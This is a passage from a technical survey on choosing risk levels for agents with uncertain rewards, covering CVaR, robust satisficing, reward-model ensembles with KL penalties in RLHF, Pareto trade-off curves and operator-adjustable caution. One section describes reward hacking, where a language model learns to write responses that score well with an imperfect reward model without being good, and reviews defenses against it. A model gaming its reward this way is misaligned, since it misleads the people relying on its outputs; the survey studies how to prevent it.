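Here, a target makes the choice of policy less sensitive to the assumed distribution than a fixed q does. At q = 0.05, the normal multiplier of 1.64 selects B, but the multiplier of 4.36 for an unknown shape selects C, so the choice depends on an assumption that the designer may be unable to check. With a target of 3, B is best under both assumptions, and only the stated confidence changes, from 95% for a normal distribution to 72% for an unknown shape. This is because, under each assumption in Yu and colleagues' list, the probability that the designer can guarantee depends only on (m − τ)/s when the mean is above the target, and it never falls as that ratio rises.

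Robust satisficing instead requires the mean return under the estimated distribution to reach the target, and then limits how fast the expected return can fall below the target as the true distribution moves away from the estimate. Ruan and colleagues show that the worst expected return within a distance θ is m − θ·s, if distance is again measured in standard deviations. The expected return therefore falls at a rate of at most s, so the rule selects the policy with the smallest s among those whose mean reaches the target. With a target of 3, the rule selects C, although in the normal case C has only an 84% chance of reaching 3, compared with 95% for B. The designer therefore has to choose both the target and what counts as reaching it reliably.

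Setting the target too high makes the probability rule select excessively risky policies. Suppose the target is 12, which is above the mean of each of the three policies. Of the three, A has the best chance of reaching it, at 40%. A fourth policy with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 100 would have a 45% chance, so the rule would select it over A, even though it could result in a huge loss.

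Using CVaR instead of a probability avoids this. The designer looks for the policy whose CVaR is at least the target τ at the smallest tail fraction q. CVaR is never above the mean, so no policy can meet a target of 12, and the designer finds out that the target is too high.

The two versions can also make the same policy look very different. Suppose the robot's detour gives a return of −100 and the target is −50, so only crossing the grey ground can meet it. Crossing returns at least −50 with 95% probability, which sounds safe. But its CVaR reaches −50 only at q = 0.43, because crossing loses 500 the other 5% of the time. A designer who sees the second figure will probably reconsider the target.

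Targets also need a meaningful scale, and the scale of an inferred reward is often set by convention. Measuring return relative to the demonstrator gives one natural target, 0, but an agent can reach it by copying the demonstrator, so it has no reason to improve. Setting a higher target requires some idea of how much improvement is possible.

### Reward ensembles and the KL coefficient

Developers of language models face a similar choice. They train a reward model on people's comparisons between responses, and then train the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is imperfect, so the language model can learn to write responses that score well without being good, which is known as reward hacking. The usual safeguard is a penalty for moving away from the starting model π_ref:

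maximize E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here r(x, y) is the reward model's score for response y to prompt x. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new model's distribution over responses is from the old model's. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty and is unrelated to the earlier β, which described how reliably people choose.

Another safeguard is to train several reward models and to be more careful where they disagree. This ensemble plays the role of a small sample from the reward posterior. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, start from three rules that Coste and colleagues introduced for combining the scores:

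- the mean of the scores;
- the minimum of the scores;
- the mean minus k times their variance, where k is a coefficient to be tuned. (Coste and colleagues call it λ, but it is not the mean weight.)

According to Hahami and colleagues, Coste and colleagues found that the two cautious rules reduced reward hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues reached similar conclusions but warned that the models in an ensemble can share mistakes. They also found that the minimum can do worse than the mean if the ensemble is small or its members are too alike.

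The size of the ensemble acts as the risk level in the minimum rule, which has no explicit one. If the scores are independent draws from a normal distribution, the lowest of three is on average 0.85 standard deviations below the mean, the lowest of five 1.16, and the lowest of ten 1.54. CVaR gives the same margins at q = 0.47, 0.30 and 0.15. The "worst case" of a five-model ensemble is therefore quite mild, and a developer who adds models to get better estimates also makes the rule stricter.

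These rules are more cautious in one respect than the criteria in earlier sections, because they score each response separately rather than a whole policy. In the earlier example with two routes, tossing a coin between them raised the worst case from −10 to −5. A rule that takes the minimum for each route separately gives −10 to both routes and to any mixture of them.

Hahami and colleagues derive the coefficient k instead of tuning it:

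1. Treat the reward of a response as uncertain, with distribution p, mean μ and variance σ².
2. Imagine an adversary who replaces p with a worse distribution Q but pays a cost of β·KL(Q ‖ p) for doing so. The cautious reward is the minimum over Q of E_Q[r] + β·KL(Q ‖ p).
3. The adversary's best choice is to multiply the probability of each reward r by exp(−r/β) and rescale, which shifts probability toward low rewards.
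4. Putting this choice back into the expression gives a cautious reward of −β·log E_p[exp(−r/β)].
5. Expanding this in powers of 1/β gives μ − σ²/(2β) plus terms that depend on the skewness and other details of the shape. For a normal distribution, those extra terms are all zero.

In the normal case, the result is the third rule with k = 1/(2β). The other two rules are the extremes of the formula in step 4, which approaches the mean as β grows and the minimum as β shrinks to zero. This k is practical because it adjusts to the scale of the rewards. If a developer doubles all rewards and also doubles β to keep the same trade-off, the penalty doubles, whereas a tuned k would have to be halved by hand.

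The weak point is step 2. The β in the training objective controls how far the language model may move from its starting point, while the β in step 2 controls how wrong the reward model might be. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that these "play distinct roles and need not coincide", but set them equal for simplicity. They suggest cβ as a more general choice for the adversary's cost, which makes the coefficient 1/(2cβ) and requires the designer to choose c.

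The same paper contains a second derivation that makes the link between β and caution look even weaker. It treats the uncertainty in a standard Bayesian way, with no adversary, and arrives at μ + σ²/(2β), a bonus for uncertainty exactly as large as the penalty in the adversarial version. A designer therefore can't use the value of β to decide whether to be cautious, because the caution comes from including the adversary.

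The tied penalty also doesn't correspond to a single value of q. It lowers the reward by σ/(2β) standard deviations, so it becomes stricter as uncertainty grows. For a normal distribution, the margin matches CVaR with q = 0.70 when σ = β, and with q = 0.06 when σ = 4β. This is desirable if large uncertainties warrant a more than proportional penalty, which the derivation assumes.

When the scores are not normal, the simple formula can be much too harsh. Suppose eight of ten reward models give a response a score of 1 and two give it 0, so the mean is 0.8:

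| β | Formula from step 4 | μ − σ²/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | −0.09 |
| 0.05 | 0.08 | −0.98 |

At small β, the simple formula gives a score below that of every model in the ensemble. Hahami and colleagues point out this problem using a similar example, but still recommend the simple formula as the default for small ensembles because the finer details of the shape are hard to estimate from a few models.

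With a fixed coefficient, the penalty is also right only if σ is accurate. If the reward models share mistakes and the spread of their scores is half the true standard deviation, the penalty is a quarter of what it should be. A developer who tunes k can compensate for this without knowing it, and Hahami and colleagues suggest that this may be part of why the tuned rule works. Their main text reports no training runs that compare 1/(2β) with a tuned coefficient, so the practical value of 1/(2β) is an open question.

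### What too much pessimism costs

Combining a cautious reward with a KL penalty protects against reward hacking twice, and the second layer can do harm. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, measured this on a task of summarizing online posts. They fine-tuned an ordinary reward model to give low scores, relative to a reference model's responses, to the responses that it would itself have picked as best, while still fitting the human comparisons. They then trained a language model with one billion parameters on each reward model, with and without a KL penalty. Another language model judged how often the summaries were better than ones written by people:

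| Reward model | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 40.8% |

With neither a pessimistic reward nor a KL penalty, the result was very poor. Either one alone brought the win rate to about 40%, and using both lowered it by four or five percentage points. The language model trained on the pessimistic reward alone moved about ten times as far from its starting point, measured by KL divergence, as the one trained with both. This suggests that the KL penalty was ruling out good summaries. Xu and colleagues report no error bars and tested only one small model, so the size of the drop is uncertain. They also didn't use a variance penalty. Still, the result is a reason to be careful with the 1/(2β) rule, which always applies a cautious reward and a KL penalty together.

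Xu and colleagues had to set a level of pessimism too. Their theory gives a formula for it. As the number of comparisons grows, the weight on pessimism shrinks relative to the weight on fitting the data. It also depends on the range of the true rewards and the complexity of the reward model. In the experiments, they set the pessimism coefficient to 0.1, following the set-up of an earlier paper on a different training method.

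*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) shows a similar gap between theory and practice. Direct preference optimization trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The paper's version, PEPO, splits the comparisons into L equal parts and trains one model on each. It then takes the minimum across the models to favor responses that are likely under all of them, so L affects how cautious the result is.

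Their analysis supports using the smallest L that still makes the estimates pessimistic with high probability, because the estimation error grows with L. For problems with a finite number of prompts and responses, they prove that this L is enough:

L = (7/2)·log(number of prompts × (number of responses)² / δ), rounded up

where δ is the accepted probability of failure. With one prompt, ten possible responses and δ = 0.05, this gives 27 models. Real language models have vastly more prompts and responses, but in the experiments two models were enough for two 7-billion-parameter systems and three were enough for an 8-billion-parameter one. With these values, performance rose and then stayed stable during training, whereas ordinary direct preference optimization improved for a few passes through the data and then got worse.

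Further increases in L lowered the win rates of both 7-billion-parameter systems. Barla and colleagues attribute this to each model having less data to learn from. But taking the minimum over more models is also more cautious, and the experiment can't separate the two effects, so it is weaker evidence than the summarization results about how much pessimism hurts performance. PEPO's developers treat L as a setting to tune in practice, which is possible because they have a judge to score the finished models.

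## Computing the whole trade-off curve

A designer can compute the best policy for every λ and choose among the finished policies, instead of fixing λ before training. Xu and Mannor (2006), in *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes*, proposed this for agents with uncertain rewards. They wanted to avoid tuning a trade-off weight because "generally no good a-priori method exists" for doing so. Risk preferences are usually too complicated to write as a formula, but people can still pick the option they like best from a curve.

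### From one optimal policy to the next

Xu and Mannor give each policy two scores. Its nominal performance P is its expected return under a best guess of the rewards. Its robustness R is its lowest expected return under any rewards in an uncertainty set. They maximize

λ·P + (1 − λ)·R

for every λ from 0 to 1. With discounted returns, the method has five steps:

1. Describe a policy by the list x, where x(s, a) is the expected discounted number of times it takes action a in state s. The environment's dynamics put linear constraints on x, and P is a weighted sum of its entries.
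2. Limit the possible rewards in each state by linear inequalities. Finding the worst rewards for a given x is then a linear program too.
3. Replace this minimization with its dual, a maximization that has the same value. The whole problem becomes one linear program, in which λ appears only in the objective.
4. Solve the program at λ = 0. If several policies tie, take the one with the best nominal performance.
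5. Raise λ until a neighboring corner of the feasible region becomes as good as the current one. Move there, and repeat until no move improves nominal performance.

The last two steps are the parametric simplex method. It finds an optimal policy for each of the infinitely many values of λ because the feasible region has finitely many corners. The number of moves between corners can grow exponentially with the size of the problem, but Xu and Mannor report that the method works well in practice.

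Suppose the method finds four policies, with invented scores:

| Policy | Expected return | Tail performance | Best for λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 68 | 44 | 0 to 0.20 |
| C | 80 | 41 | 0.20 to 0.33 |
| B | 104 | 29 | 0.33 to 0.80 |
| A | 110 | 5 | 0.80 to 1 |

Moving from B to A gains 6 points of expected return and loses 24 points of tail performance, or 4 for each point gained. The agent will give up as many as λ/(1 − λ) points of tail performance for one more point of expected return, so the switch comes at λ = 0.80, where this ratio is 4. Choosing λ in advance means setting this ratio without knowing which trade-offs are available.

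Xu and Mannor tested the method on a machine-maintenance problem. At each stage, the decision maker either replaces a machine at a known cost or keeps running it. The running cost is known only to lie within an interval, which widens as the machine ages. These were the two ends of the curve:

| Policy minimizes | Nominal cost | Worst-case cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal cost (λ = 1) | 16.79 | 29.28 |
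| Worst-case cost (λ = 0) | 18.76 | 25.68 |

Full protection lowered the worst-case cost by 12% but raised the nominal cost by 12%, so it was not clearly worthwhile. Xu and Mannor also simulated each policy 300 times with random running costs. Policies near the nominal end did best when the scoring rule penalized high costs mildly and did worse when it penalized them severely.

Their uncertainty set lets each state's rewards vary independently, so the rewards can be bad in every state at once. In the earlier example with two routes, exactly one route was bad, and tossing a coin between them raised the worst case from −10 to −5. If the routes run through different states and each can independently be worth −10, the worst case is −10 for every mixture. A sampled reward posterior avoids this because each hypothesis specifies all the rewards together.

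The method also fails when the transition probabilities are uncertain. Xu and Mannor give an example in which an agent can reach the same state by two histories. After one history, only the worst-case model leads to that state, so only worst-case performance matters there. After the other, both the nominal and worst-case models lead there, so nominal performance matters too. The best policy therefore depends on the agent's history as well as its current state.

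### The curve for CVaR

Brown and colleagues give a similar linear program for the mean and CVaR. Let pᵢ be the probability of hypothesis i, Rᵢ·x the policy's return under it, and zᵢ the shortfall of that return below the threshold σ. The program is

maximize λ·Σᵢ pᵢ(Rᵢ·x) + (1 − λ)·(σ − (1/q)·Σᵢ pᵢzᵢ)

subject to

- zᵢ ≥ σ − Rᵢ·x and zᵢ ≥ 0 for every hypothesis i;
- x(s, a) ≥ 0 for every state and action;
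- Σₐ x(s′, a) = p₀(s′) + γ·Σₛ,ₐ P(s′ | s, a)·x(s, a) for every state s′.

The last constraint makes the visits to a state equal the starts there, with probability p₀(s′), plus the discounted arrivals from other steps. The finished policy takes action a in state s with probability x(s, a) divided by the total for that state. (The paper's appendix prints a plus sign before the shortfall term, which would reward shortfalls. The formula in the main text has the correct minus sign.)

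Brown and colleagues solved this program separately at several values of λ. Since λ appears only in the objective, the parametric simplex method would also find the policies that are optimal between those values. The objective is also linear in 1/q, so the same method can vary q while λ stays fixed.

The mixture resembles Xu and Mannor's worst case. *Soft-Robust Algorithms for Batch Reinforcement Learning* shows that it equals the lowest expected return over a set of reweighted posteriors. Each hypothesis's probability can range from λ to λ + (1 − λ)/q times its original value, and these limits are the two multipliers from PG-BROIL's training rule.

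Brown and colleagues tried the program on a machine-replacement problem with four states, one for each stage of a machine's aging. In each state, the agent either replaces parts or does nothing. The cost of replacing parts has a normal distribution, and the cost of doing nothing has a gamma distribution with a low mean and a tail that grows as the machine ages. There were no demonstrations, so they sampled 2,000 reward functions from this prior. They set q = 0.01, so the tail consists of the worst 20 samples. The program has only 2,009 variables: eight action frequencies, 2,000 shortfalls and σ.

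The risk-neutral policy, which never replaced parts, had a heavy tail of bad returns. Policies with lower λ gave up a little expected return for a large gain in CVaR. The choice of distributions helps explain this, because doing nothing is cheap on average but occasionally very costly, so replacing some parts removes a lot of risk for little money. Xu and Mannor's running costs stayed within fixed intervals, and protection was much more expensive relative to its benefit. How much return a cautious policy gives up therefore depends heavily on the shape of the uncertainty, which is a good reason to look at the curve before choosing a risk level.

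Computing a curve is practical for problems of moderate size. Brown and colleagues solved a grid of 3,600 states for one value of λ in about two minutes on a laptop, so twenty values would take about 40 minutes.

### Which policies a weight can find

Sweeping λ is useful only if it can reach every efficient policy, which it can when policies may be randomized and the dynamics are known. Suppose the agent tosses a coin before each run to decide which of two policies to follow. The expected return of this blend is the average of the two expected returns. Because CVaR is concave in x, the blend's CVaR is at least the average of the two CVaRs. On a plot of CVaR against expected return, the frontier can therefore be straight or bulge outward, but it can't dent inward.

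A straight line can touch such a frontier at any point without cutting through it, and the line's slope corresponds to a value of λ. Every efficient policy is therefore optimal for some λ. Where the frontier is straight, many policies are optimal for the same λ. The solver returns only the policies at the two ends of the straight stretch, but a designer can get the others by blending those two.

Without randomization, a sweep can miss useful policies. If the invented table also included a policy E with an expected return of 90 and a tail performance of 33, none of the other four policies would beat it on both scores. But E beats C only when λ is above 0.44 and beats B only when λ is below 0.22, so the sweep would never select it. If the agent may randomize, it doesn't need E, because a blend of B and C would reach an expected return of 90 and a CVaR of at least 36.

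Randomizing between policies may not be allowed. *Soft-Robust Algorithms for Batch Reinforcement Learning* notes that randomizing treatments outside a medical trial may be unethical, and that randomized policies can be hard to evaluate and diagnose. A designer who needs a deterministic policy can set a floor for CVaR and maximize expected return subject to it. With a floor of 32, this selects E from the five policies. Raising the floor in steps traces the frontier, including the parts that lie in dents.

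Neural-network policies lose the assurance for a different reason, which is that training can stop at a policy that is only locally optimal. The policy trained at a given λ may therefore not be the best one for that λ. Averaging the parameters of two networks also doesn't average their behavior. A designer can still choose at random between two trained networks before each run, which fills any dip in the trade-off curve between them, but this can't recover good policies that training never found.

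### The cheap end and the wasteful end

A little robustness often lowers expected return very little, because small changes to the policy with the highest expected return barely affect that return, just as a small step from the top of a smooth hill barely changes one's height. The same changes can reduce risk noticeably, because the policy was not chosen to have low risk. If a change of size d lowers expected return by d² and raises CVaR by 3d, a change of 0.1 lowers expected return by 0.01 and raises CVaR by 0.3. A change of 1 lowers expected return by 1 and raises CVaR by 3, which is a tenth as much CVaR gained per point of expected return lost.

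Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2017), in *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models*, proved a version of this for decisions based on limited data. Their method penalizes an adversary for changing the data distribution, and a larger parameter δ makes the penalty smaller. At δ = 0 there is no protection. For small δ, the loss in expected reward is of order δ², apart from effects that vanish as the dataset grows, while the variance falls by an amount proportional to δ.

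They estimated both quantities by resampling the data. In a portfolio of ten assets with only 50 months of data, δ = 3 cut the variance by 42% and lowered expected utility by 0.07%. In a model for classifying breast cancer data, δ = 0.2 cut the variance by 33% and improved the average fit by 1.1%.

These examples also show problems with other ways of setting the level. In the portfolio example, choosing δ to maximize estimated expected utility gave no protection, because every positive δ lowered that estimate slightly. The conventional confidence levels of 90%, 95% and 99% gave solutions at the conservative end of the curve. Gotoh and colleagues therefore recommend estimating the curve and choosing δ from it.

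The proof doesn't directly apply to the mixture of mean and CVaR, because it concerns variance and assumes a smooth, strictly concave reward. The frontier from a linear program is made of straight segments, so even the first step away from the risk-neutral policy lowers expected return at a nonzero rate. That loss can still be small compared with the gain in CVaR. In the example of the robot and the grey ground, going round instead of crossing lowers expected return by 5 points and raises CVaR at q = 0.10 by 270 points.

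At the other end, optimizing only CVaR (λ = 0) can sacrifice expected return without improving CVaR. Suppose ten hypotheses are equally likely and q = 0.10. Two policies have a return of −5 under the worst hypothesis, but under each of the other nine, the first has a return of 0 and the second has a return of 10. Both have a CVaR of −5, so the solver may output either, although their expected returns are −0.5 and 8.5.

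Iancu and Trichakis showed in *Pareto Efficiency in Robust Optimization* (2014) that standard worst-case methods can return such inferior solutions. *Tutorials on Advanced Optimization Methods* (2020) defines a worst-case optimal solution as Pareto optimal if no alternative does at least as well in every scenario and better in at least one. Iancu and Trichakis found ways to compute Pareto optimal solutions with little extra computation, and in portfolio, inventory and project management problems these solutions could do significantly better outside the worst case. *Pareto Adaptive Robust Optimality via a Fourier-Motzkin Elimination Lens* (2020) reports similar gains for two-stage decisions, using a facility-location example.

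If every hypothesis has a positive probability, maximizing the mixture with any λ above 0 rules out a policy when another does at least as well under every hypothesis and better under one. The better policy has a higher expected return and a CVaR that is no lower, so it scores higher. A designer who wants the best possible CVaR can first find that value and then maximize expected return among the policies that achieve it.

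The last bit of protection can be a poor trade even without ties. In the invented table, moving from C to D lowers expected return by 12 points and raises tail performance by only 3.

### Curves from trained policies

Javed and colleagues tested whether PG-BROIL could trace a frontier with neural-network policies. They gave the agent a known prior over rewards, which separates the effect of λ from any errors in inferring the posterior. There were three tasks:

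| Task | Uncertain part of the reward | q |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | b times the cart's position, with b equally likely to be −1, −0.8, …, 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Pointmass | the five possible values of the grey ground | 0.04 |
| Reacher | a bonus in a red region: +2 (80%), 0 (10%) or −2 (10%) | 0.10 |

In all three, q is no larger than the probability of the worst hypothesis, so CVaR equals the worst case. The experiments therefore trace a trade-off between the mean and the worst case, much like Xu and Mannor's. They don't test CVaR as an average over several bad hypotheses.

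In CartPole, a cart balances a pole while moving along a track. Positions to the left of center are negative, and b is −0.4 on average, so each unit of distance to the left earns 0.4 per step on average but loses 0.2 in the worst case. The center is the safe choice because it earns 0 under every hypothesis. As λ fell, the trained policies had a lower expected return and a better CVaR. If the cart could pick its position directly, it would jump from the center to the far left once λ rose above 1/3. Any gradual change would have to come from the difficulty of balancing the pole or from incomplete training.

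In Reacher, a robot arm entered the red region in fewer episodes as λ fell. The region is worth +1.4 per step on average and −2 in the worst case. If entering had no effect on reaching the goal, the arm should enter when λ is above 0.59.

In Pointmass, the agent must reach a goal past grey ground. Its trade-off curve had the expected overall shape, but the policy trained at λ = 0 was worse than the one trained at λ = 0.2 on both expected return and CVaR. Exact optimization can't produce this result, because its policy for λ = 0 has the highest possible CVaR by definition. Javed and colleagues attribute the result to unstable training caused by too much focus on the tail. With q = 0.04, the tail is the single hypothesis under which the grey ground is worth −500, so at λ = 0 the other four hypotheses don't affect any update in which a run touches the grey.

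A designer who had trained only at λ = 0 would not have seen the problem, so plotting several settings also helps check the training. Switching to the entropic risk measure didn't clearly help. At λ = 0 and 0.2, the entropic robot drove through the edge of the grey ground, whereas the CVaR robot had avoided it entirely.

Pure CVaR has also proved hard to train in recent work on outcome risk, where the reward function is known. In *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026), agents balanced a pendulum and received noisy rewards when it was on one side. With q = 0.2, a standard CVaR method avoided the noisy side but learned slowly. A method that added a percentile term to CVaR earned high returns and also strongly avoided the noisy side. The difficulty may differ from the one in Pointmass, because a CVaR method for outcome risk learns mainly from its worst runs, while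 PG-BROIL rescores every run under every hypothesis.

Trained policies can come close to a true frontier if the settings stay away from the extreme. *Risk-Sensitive Mission Planning for Multi-Target On-Orbit Inspection via Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares three policies for a spacecraft with the highest mean return available at the same variance:

| Variance of return | Mean of trained policy | Best possible mean |
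|---|---|---|
| 42.3 | 8.96 | 9.38 |
| 28.7 | 7.84 | 8.22 |
| 20.2 | 6.66 | 7.07 |

The trained policies reached 94–96% of the best possible mean, and the gap stayed at about 0.4 as caution increased. The weight on risk went only from 0 to 0.3, so the experiment doesn't cover the region where PG-BROIL had trouble. Increasing caution raised the 10th percentile of return from −1.21 to 2.42, but it also lowered the mean by a fairly large 26%.

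*Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees* (Liang and Yu, 2026) sweeps the same mixture of mean and CVaR for diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. The method steers outputs toward low cost, subject to a KL penalty. On synthetic data with q = 0.2, raising the weight on CVaR from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25 steadily improved the tail. Surprisingly, pure CVaR also lowered the mean cost, from 0.706 to 0.587.

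Liang and Yu warn that CVaR doesn't guarantee such a gain. The KL penalty probably explains part of the gain. CVaR at q = 0.2 multiplies costs beyond the threshold by five, while the KL coefficient stays the same, so the steering becomes stronger relative to the penalty. When training includes a KL penalty, a plot of mean against CVaR leaves out the KL divergence, so the designer should compare settings at similar divergence.

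### What a knee can justify

A designer choosing a point on the curve may favor a knee, where the curve bends sharply. In the invented table, policy B is the knee. Moving from A to B lowers expected return by 6 points and raises tail performance by 24, while moving from B to C lowers expected return by 24 points and raises tail performance by only 12. B is the best policy for every λ between 0.33 and 0.80, so a designer who is confident that the right λ lies in that range can choose B without settling on an exact value.

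The knee doesn't show that B is safe enough. A car and a vacuum cleaner could have identical curves, and the car might still need policy D. The knee also depends on q and on whether the designer scores return or return relative to the demonstrator. Some curves, such as the straight line for an idealized CartPole, have no knee. Stretching one axis can create or hide a bend, so the range of λ for which each policy is best is a more reliable guide than the plot's shape.

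*Relatively Robust Multicriteria Decisions* offers a rule for choosing an option when the weights are unknown. For each efficient option, the rule divides the option's weighted score by the best score possible at the same weights, and takes the lowest value of this ratio over all weights. It then selects the option whose lowest ratio is highest. An option's lowest ratio always occurs when all the weight is on one criterion, so it is easy to compute.

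Among A, B, C and D, the rule selects C, which achieves at least 73% of the best score at every λ, compared with 66% for B. But if every return increases by 100, B's minimum rises to 90% and C's only to 86%, so the rule selects B. Adding the same constant to every return doesn't change which policy is best at any λ, and human comparisons often can't determine that constant. The rule therefore needs a meaningful zero point, as a target does.

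If the posterior is correct and the calculations are exact, choosing a policy after seeing the curve doesn't bias its expected return. The posterior mean return is the average of the policy's possible true returns given the evidence, regardless of how the designer chose the policy. But the designer estimates the scores of trained policies from a limited number of runs, so the policy that looks best may have scored well by luck. New runs of the chosen policy give a fairer estimate.

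For each level of robustness, *Calibrating Decision Robustness via Inverse Conformal Risk Control* (2025) calculates guaranteed upper bounds on the expected regret and on how often the truth falls outside the set of cases the decision protects against. The designer can then pick a level from the resulting curve. Calculating these bounds requires past cases in which the true outcome is known. An agent that infers its reward from people never observes the true reward, so it would need some other trusted measure of how well its past decisions turned out.

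## Letting the operator choose, before or during use

The right point on a trade-off curve depends on how the agent will be used, as the car and the vacuum cleaner show, and the designer often doesn't know this in advance. The strictest level isn't a safe default even for the car, because, as Brown and colleagues point out, a car that attends only to unlikely disasters might never merge onto a busy highway.

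*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same argument about language models. Medical and legal advice call for a small tail fraction q, while in casual conversation or creative writing too much caution makes the model less helpful and less varied. One model may serve all of these uses, and the operator is more likely than the developer to know which use applies.

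### Choosing from a menu of policies

The simplest arrangement is to train several policies and let the operator pick one. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) calls this the decision support scenario, in which users inspect the set of policies and choose informally. They can later switch to another policy in the set without new training, as *Pareto Conditioned Networks* (2022) points out.

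*Multi-Objective Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Infectious Disease Control* (2020) describes a tool for policymakers weighing public health against economic costs. At each decision point, the tool finds the best policy for each of several weights, simulates each policy, and displays its range of likely costs. The policymakers compare the ranges and choose an action.

Users usually choose by looking at such scores, according to *TREX* (2026), but policies with similar scores can behave very differently. Mone, Osika and colleagues (2026) show this in *Objective-Behavior Alignment* with a simulated submarine that trades the value of a treasure against the time needed to reach it. They placed treasures on both sides of the map, so two policies with nearly the same scores can head in opposite directions. If one side were international waters and the other belonged to a foreign state, a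 naval operator would care a great deal about the direction, but neither score includes it.

The same thing can happen with reward risk. Suppose ten reward hypotheses are equally likely. Policy L passes through a region on the left that is harmful under only one hypothesis. It returns −50 under that hypothesis and 10 under the other nine. Policy R passes through a region on the right that is harmful under only one hypothesis, a different one, and it also returns −50 under that hypothesis and 10 under the rest. Both policies have a mean return of 4 and a CVaR of −50 at q = 0.10. An operator who knows that children play on the right should prefer L, but can't use that knowledge unless the menu shows where each policy goes.

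Mone and colleagues offer a way to find such pairs. They run each policy 50 times, use a neural network to turn every run into a list of numbers that describes the behavior, and average the lists for each policy. They then flag pairs of policies that are close in score but far apart in behavior. A person still has to look at each flagged pair to decide whether the difference matters.

Summarizing each policy's most important moments separately may not help an operator compare policies, because two good agents can agree about which moments matter and act identically in them. *I Don't Think So* (2021) presents an algorithm that instead selects situations in which two agents would act differently. This should help an operator choose from a menu of risk levels, because neighboring policies may differ only in the few situations where the reward is uncertain.

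A summary can also mislead people about what the agent will do in situations it doesn't show. In *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019) found in simulations that a summary works worse when it is designed for a different way of generalizing than its reader uses. Their study with human participants found that people generalize differently in different contexts, and that matching the summary to how they generalize can help. Before relying on a menu, a designer could check whether operators can predict what a policy will do in situations its summary omits.

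### Adjusting caution while the agent runs

An operator may want a risk level between two of those offered. If the designer trained a separate policy for each level, it is risky to guess the behavior in between from the policies on either side. In *User-Interactive Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Swazinna, Udluft and Runkler (2022) found that a small change in an earlier method's setting often produced very different behavior. They instead trained a single policy that takes the setting as an input.

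Their method, LION, is for offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns only from recorded data. The setting, called f here (they call it λ), runs from 0, where the policy copies the controller that produced the data, to 1, where it is free to pursue the highest predicted reward. For each simulated training run, LION draws a value of f, gives it to the policy, and maximizes the discounted sum of

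f · (predicted reward) − (1 − f) · (squared distance from the original controller's action)

The predicted reward is the lowest prediction from several models of the environment. Swazinna and colleagues found that the policy needs the most training at the two extremes, so nearly two thirds of the values drawn for f fall within 0.01 of 0 or 1. An extra penalty at f = 0 keeps the policy close to the recorded actions.

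The operator starts at f = 0 and checks that the agent behaves like the familiar controller. They then raise f in small steps and go back if they dislike the result. Swazinna and colleagues tested LION on 16 datasets from a simulated industrial control problem. With the best f for each dataset, LION matched or beat the best earlier method on 13. As f increased, performance usually rose to a single peak and then fell, so the peak is easy to find.

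They also simulated an operator who raises f by 0.05 at a time and stops when performance drops. MOPO, the earlier method in the last column, used separately trained policies and a similar stopping rule:

| Original controller | Random actions in the data | Final f | Return with LION | Return with MOPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 40% | 1.0 | −102.4 | −107.2 |
| Mediocre | none | 0.2 | −70.8 | −87.8 |
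| Optimized | 60% | 0.35 | −58.9 | −72.4 |

The final settings range from 0.2 to 1.0, which supports waiting to choose until the agent is in use. However, the experiment involved no people, and its stopping rule depends on seeing the true return. An operator whose agent is uncertain about its reward can't see the true return and must judge from the agent's behavior whether it is doing what they want.

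An operator can also miss rare failures when adjusting the risk level in small steps. If a new setting causes a disaster once in 1,000 runs, an operator who watches 100 runs has a 90% chance of seeing none.

LION's setting resembles CVaR of return relative to the demonstrator, where a small tail fraction q pulls the agent toward imitation. But f measures distance from familiar actions, and the same distance can be harmless in one place and dangerous in another, whereas q takes the size of the possible loss into account.

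### A language model that takes q as an input

Liu and colleagues make q itself the input. A language model's responses to a prompt vary by chance, and their criterion is the average score of the worst fraction q of those responses. The score G of a response is its reward minus the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. Each training round works as follows:

1. Draw eight prompts, and for each prompt draw a value of q from 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9.
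2. Generate 32 responses to each prompt, with q as an additional input to the model.
3. Use a small second network to predict the threshold σ for that prompt and that q.
4. Give each response the value σ − (1/q)·(σ − G)₊, the expression inside the CVaR formula.
5. Make responses with higher values more likely. Raise the predicted threshold if less than a fraction q of the responses fall below it, and lower it if more do.

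Every response above the threshold gets the same value, σ, so improving one further doesn't raise its value. Below the threshold, each extra point of G adds 1/q to the value. Earlier risk-averse fine-tuning used one fixed q and picked out the worst responses in each batch. Liu and colleagues learn the threshold instead, partly because this makes the training easier to analyze.

They compared several ways of giving q to the model. Writing it into the prompt worked worse than letting it change the model's parameters. In the version they recommend, the original parameters stay frozen and training produces five sets of small adjustments to the attention layers, which control how the model combines information from different words. A gating network converts q into five weights that sum to one, and the model adds the weighted sum of the adjustments to its original parameters. The gate has to be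 learned because CVaR does not change in proportion to q, especially when q is small. For a model with 70 million parameters, this adds about 1% to the parameter count and 8% to the training time.

The operator can also choose values of q between the trained ones. Liu and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the model's CVaR at any q in the trained interval falls short of the best achievable CVaR by at most

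ε + 2Lh

where ε is the largest shortfall at the trained values, h is the largest gap between neighboring values, and L is a constant. A bound of this form holds if neither the best achievable CVaR nor the model's own CVaR changes by more than L per unit of q. Each can then change by at most Lh between a trained value and a value in the adjacent gap.

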